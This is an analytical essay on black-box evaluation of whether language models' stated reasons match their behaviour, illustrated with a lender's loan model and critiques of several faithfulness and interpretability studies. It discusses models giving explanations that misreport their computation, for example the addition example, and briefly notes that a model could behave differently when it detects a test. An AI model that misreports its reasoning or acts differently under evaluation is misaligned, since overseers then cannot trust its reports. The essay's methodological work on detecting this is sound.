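The sharpest apparent conflict is between two studies that both use the Pima diabetes table. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations were more helpful on this table than on any other, but in STaDS the correlation between stated and measured importance on it averages about −0.05. The studies used different models, and most of those in STaDS are small, but even a single model could produce both results. If it ranks blood sugar as the most important field, and its answers do depend on blood sugar, the explanation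 will help an observer. The correlation could still be low if its ranking of the other seven fields is wrong, or if the leave-any-out scores are too noisy to confirm a correct ranking.

The results of Mayne and colleagues conflict with AlMarri and colleagues' general claim that models can't identify what a field does to their predictions. If the explanations contained nothing true about any field's influence, they would be unlikely to help observers on so many tables. The conflict may be due to the models tested, since AlMarri and colleagues used four with at most nine billion parameters each. The stated reasons of Gemma, the largest of the four, agreed most with its Shapley values, and Mayne and colleagues also found the weakest explanations among very small models.

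The studies are consistent with the idea that models explain their predictions mostly from general knowledge of the subject. The STaDS rankings follow the statistics of the table more closely than they follow the model's behaviour, AlMarri and colleagues suspect that field names shape the answers, and borrowed explanations work almost as well as a model's own. Explanations based on general knowledge will be accurate only when the model predicts in the usual way, and the lender most needs them when it doesn't.

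To test for this, the lender can ask a second model the same question about the 200 applicants, show it the first model's labels, and compare both models' stated rankings with the first model's flip rates. If the second model's ranking fits just as well, the lender has learned nothing from the first model's answer that an outsider couldn't have worked out.

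## Reading the three results together

Accuracy and reliance require labels matched to the right rows, and faithfulness requires reliance that the evaluator can measure. An evaluator should therefore read accuracy first, then reliance, then faithfulness, though a model can be faithful without being accurate.

### Which results depend on which

Li and colleagues match labels to rows by position, which works only if any missing or extra labels come at the end of the list. Across 15 tables and nine models, the number of labels matched the number of rows in 11 of the 135 zero-shot results, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1-mini. The other 124 accuracy figures depend on the unchecked assumption that the missing or extra labels came at the end.

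Misalignment also distorts flip rates. If the lender's model labels 20% of applicants "default" and one run is shifted by a row, about 32% of the labels will appear to change, even though each applicant's label was the same in both runs.

A model that gives everyone the same label, whichever field the evaluator deletes, has no measurable reliance on any field. Every flip rate is zero, so all the fields tie and the correlation with the stated ranking is undefined. Software may still return a number. For example, if the evaluator ranks all five tied fields third and uses the short formula for Spearman's correlation, the result is 0.5 for every possible stated ranking.

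In STaDS, Llama3-8B gave every car in the car table the same label when it was given no examples, and its leave-any-out scores had a spread of 0.00. Li and colleagues still report a faithfulness score of 0.31. Gemma-4B also gave every car the same label, with the same accuracy, but its score is −0.943, which the paper marks as significant. Neither score should count for or against either model's honesty. If such a model also returns probabilities, the evaluator can try using them to measure reliance.

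Low accuracy isn't evidence that a model's stated reasons are false. A model that mistakes debt for savings can predict badly and still correctly rank debt as the biggest influence on its predictions.

### The four regions in STaDS

Li and colleagues plot penalised accuracy against the correlation between stated and measured importance, which gives four regions. They describe an accurate and faithful model as a "reliable expert-like decision-maker". An accurate but unfaithful model predicts well but gives misleading reasons, while an inaccurate but faithful one correctly reports which fields it uses but predicts badly. Models in the fourth region are neither accurate nor faithful. The table shows their examples with the few-shot scores, and adds for comparison the accuracy of giving every row the same label.

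| Region | Example | Penalised accuracy | Same label for every row | Stated and measured importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, faithful | Gemini 2.5 Pro on Iris | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.800 |
| Inaccurate, faithful | GPT-4.1-mini on Iris | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.800 |
| Accurate, unfaithful | GPT-4.1-mini on breast cancer | 0.732 | 0.714 | 0.217 |
| Inaccurate, unfaithful | Most small open models | Below 0.5 | Varies | Below 0.4 |

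The baselines undermine two of these examples. GPT-4.1-mini counts as inaccurate on Iris, where it beats the baseline by 33 percentage points, and as accurate on breast cancer, where its lead is only two points. The two labels should be swapped if the model is judged by how much it improves on always giving the same answer.

The plot may also combine results that don't belong together, because it shows zero-shot and few-shot accuracy separately while the paper publishes only one correlation for each model and table. GPT-4.1-mini's penalised accuracy on breast cancer is 0.348 without examples and 0.732 with them, so it appears in two different regions of the plot with the same correlation of 0.217. A deletion test run in one setting doesn't show what the model relied on in the other.

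Some models don't belong in any region. DeepSeek-Llama-8B gave every patient in the Pima diabetes table the same label, both with and without examples, so its measured ranking may reflect only format errors. Its correlation of 0.952 on that table, one of the highest in the study, would otherwise make it inaccurate but faithful.

### The Iris example

Li and colleagues credit both Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini with "genuine concept understanding" on Iris. But they classify GPT-4.1-mini as inaccurate on that table, so it isn't clear what accuracy contributes to the claim.

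The agreement is also weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text reports correlations of about 0.9 for both models, but the tables give 0.800. With four fields and no ties, the coefficient can change only in steps of 0.2, so it cannot be 0.9. Mistral-7B also had a correlation of 0.8 on Iris, although its accuracy was about chance (0.320 without examples and 0.367 with them). If all nine models had ranked the fields at random, three or more would have reached 0.8 about 18% of the time.

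Gemini's measured ranking is based on very little data. The standard deviation of its accuracy losses across the four fields was 0.03, which is about one flower in the few-shot test of 30, or four or five in the full table of 150.

Iris is a poor dataset for testing this claim. A model could get the labels right by having memorized the dataset. It could also match the statistical ranking, as Gemini did, by having memorized the textbook fact that petal measurements separate the species best.

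Agreement is more informative when general knowledge gives the wrong answer. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) creates this situation to test explanations that a language model writes about other classifiers. It removes the most important field from each classifier, such as glucose from one that predicts diabetes. General medical knowledge still links glucose to diabetes, but the classifier can no longer use glucose. The test then derives five predictions from each explanation. Each prediction pairs an edit to the row with the class that the explanation implies.

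An evaluator could adapt this test to Iris by giving every flower the same petal length and width, then asking the model why it labelled some flowers differently. Petal size can't be the reason, so an explanation that still cites it is recited. An explanation may leave it out only because the columns are visibly constant, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a fail.

### A verdict on the loan model

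The lender now has the outcomes of 200 new applicants, 140 of whom repaid. It runs the model on them without examples, one applicant per prompt, and gets 200 valid labels. The model labels 156 applicants correctly, for an accuracy of 0.78. Always answering "repay" would score 0.70, and a logistic regression fitted to the lender's first 200 applicants scores 0.80.

The lender then deletes each field in turn and counts how many labels change. It also asks the model to rank the fields by how many of its labels would change if each were deleted.

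| What changed | Labels flipped | Flip rate | Measured position | Stated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments deleted | 44 | 22% | 1 | 1 |
| Debt deleted | 24 | 12% | 2 | 3 |
| Income deleted | 20 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| Postcode deleted | 18 | 9% | 4 | 5 |
| Years in job deleted | 2 | 1% | 5 | 4 |
| Nothing (repeat run) | 6 | 3% | – | – |

The language model's format is fine, and its predictions are probably better than the baseline's. Suppose it labelled 40 applicants "default", 28 of them correctly. It then beats the baseline on 28 and loses on 12, a split that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The logistic regression's lead of four applicants is too small to show that it is more accurate. But it costs almost nothing to run and the lender can inspect its weights, so the lender has no strong reason to prefer the language model.

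The model's stated reasons are partly right. They rank missed payments first, and missed payments clearly matter most. They also rank income above debt, but the measured difference is only four labels and could easily be due to chance. Changing years in job flips fewer labels than repeating the same prompt does, so there is no evidence that the model uses that field.

The model ranks postcode last, below years in job, but deleting it flips 18 labels, while running the same prompt again flips 6. If no applicant flipped in both runs, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. The lender singled out postcode before the test, so it didn't just pick the most suspicious of five results. The ranking is probably wrong about postcode, the field that worries the lender most.

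### How a single score hides the postcode

The squared differences between the stated and measured positions add up to 4, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. With a penalised accuracy of 0.78, the model would fall in the accurate and faithful region of STaDS, alongside Gemini on Iris.

The rank correlation does not reflect the size of the gaps between the fields' flip rates. Swapping postcode and years in job, which are eight percentage points apart, lowers the correlation as much as swapping debt and income, which are two points apart. Another model with the same flip rates could list the fields in the order debt, missed payments, postcode, income, years in job. It would also score 0.8, but its list would disclose that postcode matters.

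The correlation is also unstable. It would be 0.9 if five more labels had flipped when the lender deleted income, or 0.3 if seven more had flipped when it deleted postcode instead. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.133, so the correlation doesn't establish that the rankings agree better than random ones. The evidence about postcode is stronger because it comes from 200 applicants, while the correlation comes from five fields.

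Published results show similar problems with individual fields. In the breast cancer table used by Mayne and colleagues, highly misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when two patients differed in radiation therapy as when they didn't. Degree of malignancy influenced the answers most, but differences in it didn't make misleading explanations more common. So an explanation can be reliable about the most influential field and unreliable about a less influential one. Mayne and colleagues call their score an average-case measure and warn that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

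AlMarri and colleagues found a mismatch on real loans between Gemma-2-9B's explanation and its Shapley values. The explanation was that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but the Shapley values showed that high ratios raised the model's predicted chance of repayment. Gemma-2-9B also predicted best of the three language models they tested, with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.65 for the others and 0.73 for LightGBM. They checked only two fields this closely, so this one example is little evidence of how common such mismatches are.

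### A follow-up test for postcode

The 18 flipped labels could be partly chance. They could also mean that the model counts a missing postcode against the applicant, or that it bases its predictions on where applicants live. Only the last would be discrimination by neighbourhood. The shorter prompt is unlikely to be the explanation, because deleting years in job also shortens the prompt and flips almost no labels.

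The lender can separate these possibilities with another 200 applicants. It doesn't need to know whether they repaid, because flip rates compare the model only with itself. It adds a meaningless record number to every prompt and makes six runs, or 1,200 calls:

1. The original prompt.
2. The original prompt again.
3. The prompt without the postcode.
4. The prompt with a different postcode from the lender's list.
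5. The prompt with a different number of years in the job.
6. The prompt with a different record number.

If changing the postcode flips about 9% of labels, while the repeat run and edits to the record number and years in job each flip about 3%, the model relies on where applicants live and its ranking is wrong. If only deleting the postcode has an effect, the ranking is still wrong about deletion, but the lender has much less reason to suspect discrimination. If neither changing nor deleting the postcode flips more labels than the repeat run, the first result was probably chance.

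The lender should then ask the model about particular edits, such as whether applicant 17 would get a different label in postcode 5530. It should choose equal numbers of applicants whose labels did and didn't change, because a model that always says "no" would otherwise be right about 91% of the time. If the model answers these questions well, it can report its use of postcode when asked directly, and the lender should distrust only its overall rankings. If it keeps denying that postcode affects its labels, the reasons it gives are false.

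Meanwhile, the lender could leave postcode out. It would need to check how accurate the model is without postcode, but it wouldn't have to rely on the model's statements.

### Predicting a decision and explaining it

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers studying human choices give language models too much credit. A model may correctly predict which gamble people take and add that they were avoiding losses. This is evidence that the model has captured a pattern in people's choices and can write plausible reasons for them. It isn't evidence that the stated reason produced the choice, because a model could predict the choice correctly and then make up a plausible reason for it.

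Wang sets four conditions for calling something an explanation. The researcher must say what the explanation is about, such as sensitivity to losses. The evidence must rule out the weaker possibilities the study leaves open, including that the model predicts choices and separately generates a story about them. The test must suit the claim, so a claim about losses requires gambles in which avoiding losses and avoiding risk lead to different choices. The conclusion must apply only to the task and the people tested.

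One objection is that people also invent reasons for their choices. Wang replies that this is why psychologists treat what people say as data to check, which seems right. A loan officer's account of a rejection needs checking too. Another objection is that an explanation only has to be useful to its reader. That may be enough for a teacher illustrating a theory, but a rejected applicant might spend a year paying off debt because of a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

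Wang writes about human decisions and treats faithfulness to the model's own computation as a separate question. The lender has to make a similar distinction, because flip rates are evidence about the model, not about borrowers. AlMarri and colleagues report that higher interest rates raised the chance of repayment predicted by LightGBM but lowered the chance predicted by all three language models. All four models predicted better than chance, so we can't tell from predictive success how interest rates affect borrowers.

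The same discipline applies to each result in a black-box evaluation.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels matched to the right rows | The model followed the format | Whether it used the rows |
| Accuracy above simple baselines on unseen cases | It can predict outcomes for similar cases | Which fields it used, and why the outcomes occur |
| Reasons that experts find sensible | It can write plausible reasons | Whether its predictions depend on them |
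| More flips after an edit than after repetition or a dummy edit | Its predictions depend on the edited field, under that edit | How it processes the field |
| A stated ranking that matches reliable flip rates | Its description fits its behaviour on these cases | Whether general knowledge would have produced the same ranking |
| Correct answers about edits where general knowledge is wrong | It can report this part of its behaviour | Whether it can report the rest |

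For the lender's model, the results support the claims about format, prediction and dependence on missed payments, but even with a correlation of 0.8, they don't support a general claim that its explanations are faithful.

### What a report must state

For other people to check an evaluation like this, the report should state:

- the exact model version, settings and test dates, and every prompt in full, including the number of rows per prompt;
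- where the table came from, how the evaluator split it, and what checks for contamination found;
- the raw answers, the rules for extracting labels, and the number of missing, invalid and repeated answers in every run, including the deletion runs;
- how often the model gave each label, and its accuracy beside the majority-class baseline and a simple trained model, with intervals;
- the exact edit made to each field, the number of labels that flipped in each direction, and the number that flipped in identical runs;
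- the exact question about reasons, every ranking the model gave, and the stated and measured positions of each field beside any correlation;
- the claim that the evaluator makes from these results, and the model, table and kind of case to which it applies.

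## What the results cannot show about the model's internals

Suppose the lender's follow-up test shows that changing an applicant's postcode flips labels. The lender then knows that the predictions depend on postcode, but not how the model gets from a postcode to a label. The model might link postcodes to house prices, or it might have picked up something about one district. More queries would cover more of the untested rows, but they wouldn't show the computation that produces the labels.

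### Untested rows and unseen computation

A function here assigns a label to every possible row. If each of the lender's five fields could take only ten values, there would be 100,000 possible rows. After the lender tests 200 of them, each of the other 99,800 could still have either label, so 2 to the power of 99,800 functions fit the results. Testing each further row halves that number. If the model always gives the same answer to the same row, testing all 100,000 would leave one function.

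Even then, the lender wouldn't know how the model computes that function. One program might label an applicant "default" when debt divided by income is more than 0.5. Another might double the debt and check whether the result exceeds income, and a third might look up the applicant's row in a stored list. The three programs agree on the label for every applicant, so the lender can't distinguish them by testing the labels.

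Most of the functions that fit 200 rows are implausible, and evaluators ignore them because they assume that a model treats similar applicants similarly. Evaluators cannot avoid making some assumption of this kind. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which loosely means that if every function is equally likely, no method of guessing the untested labels is better on average than any other.

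Random sampling gives a narrower guarantee without that assumption. Suppose the lender fixes a rule in advance, such as "default if two or more payments missed", and it matches the model's labels for all 200 randomly chosen applicants. The lender can then be 95% confident that the rule and the model disagree on fewer than 1.5% of applicants from the same population, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one mismatch (0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05). With 2,000 applicants, the limit falls to 0.15%.

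That guarantee doesn't rule out rare triggers. If the model rejects everyone from one postcode, and one applicant in 1,000 lives there, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of including nobody from that postcode. The guarantee also covers only the population sampled, so a lender that tested only salaried applicants can't apply it to self-employed ones. A model that can distinguish test inputs from real ones may also behave differently outside the test.

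### Matching Claude with 252 classifiers

Garnelo and Czarnecki compared Claude Opus 4.6's answers with those of 252 versions of standard classifiers to try to describe how the model makes predictions. They had no access to its weights or activations, and they call their account behavioural, not mechanistic.

They began with their 20 tasks about points on a plane. This time each prompt contained 60 labelled points, and Claude labelled a grid of 400 points covering the same area. They took Claude's most common answer for each grid point and ranked the classifiers by how often each one gave the same label. A Gaussian process came first, agreeing 91.6% of the time, and the method that copies the label of the nearest example agreed 91.0% of the time. The top five were all Gaussian processes.

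Nearest neighbour uses only the closest example, while a Gaussian process combines many examples and gives the closer ones more influence. But Claude's labels matched the Gaussian process on only 48 more of the 8,000 grid points than they matched nearest neighbour. Based on the two percentages alone, the classifiers could disagree with each other on between 48 and 1,392 points. If they disagree on 1,000, and each task has only two labels, Claude's label matched the Gaussian process on 524 of them and nearest neighbour on 476. That is very weak evidence for either method, especially since neighbouring grid points tend to get the same label and the best match was chosen from 252 candidates.

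More well-chosen queries could help separate the two methods. Both give the same label at most of the grid points, so the evaluator should place new points only where they disagree, and should choose both methods before seeing Claude's answers to those points. Garnelo and Czarnecki describe Claude's behaviour in two dimensions more loosely, as "distance-based", and their data support this description better than they support any single classifier. The closest matches for an open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, were different classifiers from Claude's, but they were all distance-based too.

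Even if the model's predictions matched nearest neighbour perfectly, they would not show how the model computes them. One program could find the nearest example by measuring the distance from the new point to all 60. Another could divide the plane in advance into 60 regions, one around each example, and look up which region contains the new point. Both programs would label every point identically.

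### Why nothing matched on wider tables

On the 11 benchmark tables, the best of the 252 classifiers matched only 64.8% of Claude's predictions. No type of classifier stood out, since the top 30 all scored between 64.0% and 64.8% and included methods as different as shallow random forests and very smooth Gaussian processes.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether Claude might follow a standard classifier but fall back on the most common label more often as tables get wider. They replaced a share of each classifier's predictions with the most common label, let the share depend on the number of columns, and tuned it to match Claude as closely as possible. Agreement with Claude rose by at most 0.64 percentage points. They conclude that an ordinary classifier plus this kind of noise doesn't explain the failure.

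Another kind of noise could still explain the low agreement. Suppose Claude followed nearest neighbour on 30% of the rows in a two-class table and guessed at random on the rest. It would match nearest neighbour on 65% of rows (30% plus half of 70%), which is almost exactly the best figure in the study. Adding the same share of random guesses to the classifier would lower agreement to about 55%, because its guesses would be independent of Claude's.

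Repeating the same prompts would test this explanation. If Claude were choosing at random in this way, two runs would also agree on only about 55% of rows. If they agreed on 95%, Claude would be following some consistent method that the 252 classifiers don't include. Neither result would reveal how Claude computes its predictions, but the lender would know whether there was a stable pattern to look for.

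The library also lacks a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the original numbers, as Claude did. Garnelo and Czarnecki rescaled the columns for nearest neighbour and other methods that are sensitive to scale. Without rescaling, nearest neighbour would have compared applicants almost entirely by income and debt, and it might have matched Claude better. So a simple method outside this library might score higher than 64.8%, the best score within it.

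### Two accounts of addition on a clock

Even when a task is small enough to test every possible input, an evaluator may not be able to tell how a model computes its answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing by 59. A clock does the same with 12 in place of 59, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks answered all 3,481 possible questions correctly, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would find no difference between them.

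Zhong and colleagues looked inside and concluded that the networks used different algorithms. Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle.

- **Clock:** add the angles of the two numbers and read off the number at the resulting angle.
- **Pizza:** find the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is, or which slice of the pizza.

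The Pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. The Pizza network used several circles, with the numbers in different orders, to compensate. Left with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right, and with three it got 91.4%.

Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetry compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the network's internal representation of each number, so measuring it requires internal access. It is close to 100% if the network treats the two numbers alike, as Pizza does. Distance irrelevance is low if the score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the numbers are, which is typical of Pizza. It can be calculated from the scores alone, so an evaluator with access to them might have noticed a difference that did not show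 in the answers, though interpreting it would have been much harder.

Two papers from 2025 challenge the conclusion. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* examined a Clock network and a Pizza network and found the same general strategy in both. Each group of neurons favours a set of evenly spaced answers, such as roughly every fourth number, and the groups together single out the right one. On this account, Clock and Pizza are different low-level versions of one algorithm.

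In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and studied whole groups of neurons together. In both networks, the first layer after the attention step (where the network combines information about the two numbers) produced a filled disc. Midpoints make this pattern, whereas adding angles would have put the points on the edge of a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

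| Measurement | "Pizza" network | "Clock" network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Variation in first-layer values that a flat disc captures | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The first-layer evidence is a serious problem for the original description of the Clock network. But two networks can produce the same shape at one layer and use it differently later, and the other measurements do differ. So part of the dispute is about how much detail must match for two computations to count as the same algorithm. Researchers have argued about this even for networks that only add two numbers, where they have every weight and every possible input, so the question is unlikely to be settled quickly for a model that labels loan applicants.

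### A correct answer with the wrong explanation

A language model can also give an explanation that fits its answers but not its computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

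Asking for the sum can't expose this mismatch, because the school method also gives 95. Wrong answers might provide a clue. Someone who uses the school method but forgets to carry gets 85. A model that never made such mistakes but was sometimes off by one or two would probably be using a different method. This evidence is only indirect, though, and there is none if the model is always right. The tracing relied on a simplified stand-in for the model, so it needed checking too.

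Psychologists encountered this problem earlier when studying human judgement. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), Paul Hoffman argued that a formula can predict a clinician's judgements well from the information the clinician used, without describing how the clinician thinks. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

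Suppose a loan officer rejects anyone who has missed three payments, then anyone whose debt is more than half their income, and accepts everyone else. A weighted sum of missed payments, debt and income might reproduce 95% of these decisions and be useful for predicting them, even though the officer never adds anything up. Similarly, flip rates and Shapley values summarise how a language model's predictions respond to the fields, but they don't show how the model computes those predictions. Shapley values also have limits as summaries.

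Wang's condition that a test must suit the claim also applies here. Flip rates can support the claim that the lender's model used postcode, but claims about what it did first or how it combined postcode with debt need different evidence.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) argues that many tests of faithfulness measure only self-consistency. These tests compare a model's explanation with its answers, often after someone edits the input. Both are outputs of the model, so agreement between them doesn't show that the explanation describes the model's internal process.

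This objection is correct, and it applies to decision faithfulness. The lender compares a ranking the model wrote with labels it also wrote. In the addition example, the explanation was consistent with the answer but wrong about the computation. Decision faithfulness is defined by behaviour, so a good score supports only a claim about behaviour, not the claim that the model's explanations "reveal its reasoning".

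But people often need to predict a model's behaviour, not know how it works inside. A rejected applicant wants to know whether paying off a debt would change the decision, and a regulator wants to know whether a different address would change it. An explanation that answers these questions correctly is useful even if the model computes its decisions in an unexpected way. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped observers predict a model's answers to similar cases, and that result is valuable whatever it shows about the model's internals.

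An evaluator can learn more about the internals from a failed test than from a passed one, because the model's computation has to produce the observed behaviour. If changing only the postcode reliably flips labels, the computation must use postcode, and any explanation that leaves postcode out is wrong about both the behaviour and the internals. If no labels flip, the model may still use postcode for applicants unlike those in the test.

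Settling for self-consistency is hardest to justify when the lender needs to know how a model will treat applicants it can't test yet. One model might treat postcode 5512 as risky because it associates the area with low house prices, while another has learned only that 5512 is bad. The two could agree on all of this year's applicants. If house prices in 5512 doubled and the prompt included them, the first model's predictions might change while the second's stayed the same. Knowing how a model computes its predictions would help the lender anticipate this, but a ranking of the fields wouldn't.

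### Testing what a model learns next

Some evaluators can train a model further even though they can't interpret its weights. Vafa and colleagues use this access to study a model's inductive bias, its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. In their method, called an inductive bias probe, the evaluator proposes a hidden structure, such as the arrangement of pieces on a game board, and creates many small datasets whose labels depend only on that structure. The evaluator then trains a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and looks at its predictions for new inputs.

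For yes-or-no labels, the probe has two scores. One measures how often inputs with the same hidden structure get the same prediction, and the other measures how often inputs with different structures get different predictions. Both are needed because a model that gives every input the same label would get a perfect score on the first. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 is perfect.

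In their best-known experiment, they trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new orbits accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which in Newton's law depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to describe them returned expressions such as cos(cos(2.19 × mass)). The same program found Newton's law when given predictions from a simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities.

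This is good evidence that predicting orbits well doesn't require a usable version of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues overstate one detail, though. They ran the formula search on five samples, got five different formulas, and concluded that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same network after the same further training, so a single function produced all the predictions. The incompatible formulas mainly show that none of them describes that function well.

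They also trained networks on the board game Othello, where the probe and a simpler test gave conflicting results. One transformer chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its probe scores were 0.703 and 0.624, no better than the 0.708 and 0.843 of an identical network not trained on the game. Yet when both networks were then trained to predict which player had more pieces on the board, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The Othello training had clearly taught it something useful about the board, so a low probe score isn't evidence that a model has learned nothing about the structure in question.

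In the probe, the Othello networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. This makes sense because they were trained only to predict the next move, which they can do well without tracking every piece.

The method also allows an evaluator who can't train the model to put the invented datasets in the prompt. Vafa and colleagues tried this on a small scale with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the path of a planet in five solar systems, with the size of the force at ten of 450 moments, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have known Newton's law and failed to see that it applied.

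The lender could use the same idea to check whether its model responds to debt as a share of income. It would write many small sets of invented applicants, each with arbitrary labels that depend only on that share, and ask the model to label new applicants. If applicants with the same share usually get the same label, even when their incomes are very different, the model can learn from examples to label applicants by that share. This wouldn't show that the model uses the share when it labels real applicants without examples, or how it would calculate the share.

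### Reading a different model's activations

Activations can improve a black-box model's predictions without revealing anything about its internals. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, such as whether they will finish or stop early, from the plans researchers register in advance. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to correspond to something people can name, such as "laboratory confirmation of cancer".

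The autoencoder reads Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Shen finds which named features tend to appear in the plans of past trials that finished and which in the plans of those that stopped early, and writes the ones present in a new plan as short notes. A different model reads the notes and makes the prediction. For trial completion, the notes raised the balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the two classes) of deepseek-v4-flash from 61.0% to 71.2%, and that of GPT-5.6-terra from 62.9% to 70.8%. In one version of the test on the same task, reversing the direction of every note put deepseek-v4-flash 18.2 points below its score without notes, so its answers depended on what the notes said.

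All the activations come from Llama, so the autoencoder does not audit the model that makes the prediction, although the title could suggest that it does. The notes are statistics about past trials and don't describe how deepseek-v4-flash or GPT-5.6-terra works internally. The evidence about those models comes from ordinary black-box tests.

One of these tests is useful for judging the others. Shen asked the two language models to quote the passages behind their predictions, deleted those passages and asked again. He also ran the test on a simple statistical model that adds up weights for the named features. Its explanations are exact, because the weights it reports are the ones it uses. For predictions of trial completion, deleting the passages the statistical model cited changed its prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages. The ratio was 1.4 for deepseek-v4-flash and 1.2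 for GPT-5.6-terra. For 37% of the plans, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability without any of the evidence it had cited.

Even the statistical model's prediction moved in the expected direction for only 79% of plans, compared with 68% to 74% for the language models across two tasks. An exact explanation can therefore fail a deletion test about a fifth of the time. One likely reason is that a feature counts as present if it is active anywhere in the text, so deleting one passage may not remove it. Evaluators who run deletion tests on language models should also test a simple model whose workings they know, to see how high an exact explanation can score.

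### Checking claims about internals

Internal access gives an evaluator more to test, but descriptions of a model's internals can also be wrong. A language model named Shen's features after seeing texts in which each feature was active. A model that saw only the name then had to pick out other texts in which the feature was active. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 (16%) passed. Without this test, an evaluator would have had mostly names that sounded right but didn't reliably identify their features.

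As a control, Shen repeated the naming process with untrained features built from random numbers. Among the features selected for predicting trial completion, 46% of the autoencoder's and 20% of the random ones passed the naming test. When the test also included texts in which a feature was only weakly active, the figures fell to 25% and 4%. The autoencoder's features are much easier to name than the random ones, but a name that passes the easier test is weak evidence that the feature means anything in particular.

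A correct name also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Vafa and colleagues make this point about the common technique of training a small classifier to read a fact from a model's activations. The activations may contain many facts, and the classifier doesn't show which of them affect the output. If the lender could read postcode from its model's activations, it would learn only that the information was there, which is expected because the postcode is in the prompt.

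To find out whether the model uses a feature, the evaluator has to change it inside the model and see whether the predictions change as expected. This works like editing a field in the table and has the same weaknesses: the edit may disturb other things, and more than one account of the computation may predict the same result. Zhong and colleagues edited their networks internally by reducing them to one circle at a time, and the accuracy changed as their two algorithms predicted. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the same trained networks and still reached a different conclusion.
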